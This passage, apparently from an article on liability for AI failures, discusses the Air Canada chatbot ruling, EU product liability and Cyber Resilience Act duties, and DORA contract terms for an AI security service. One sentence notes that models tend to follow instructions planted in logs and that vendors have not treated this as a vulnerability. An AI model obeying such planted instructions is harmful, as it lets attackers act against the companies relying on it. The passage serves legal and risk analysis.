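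A company is unlikely to escape liability by blaming the model. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who had been misinformed by its chatbot, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. This small-claims decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but no legal system currently treats a chatbot as a legal person that can pay damages.

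New EU product liability rules will do little to help business customers. They cover software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, but only individuals can claim compensation. The rules also exclude damage to data used for professional purposes. In 2025, the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability.

Vendors have their own reporting duty under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which since 11 September 2026 has required makers of many software products to report a vulnerability within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. The law's definition of a vulnerability might be broad enough to include a model's tendency to follow instructions in a log. But Microsoft and Google have declined to treat particular cases of this kind as flaws that qualified for an urgent fix or a reward, and no regulator appears to have settled whether the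 definition covers them.

Contracts can remove some of this uncertainty. Under DORA, financial companies' contracts must already oblige technology providers to help during an incident, free or at a price agreed beforehand. The hosting company could ask for the same term and add a deadline in hours for the security firm to report a suspected breach. It would also need a right to the model's full records after the contract ends, and a clause naming who may change the threshold for closing alerts. Without that clause, each company might leave the threshold to the other and discover this only after the theft.
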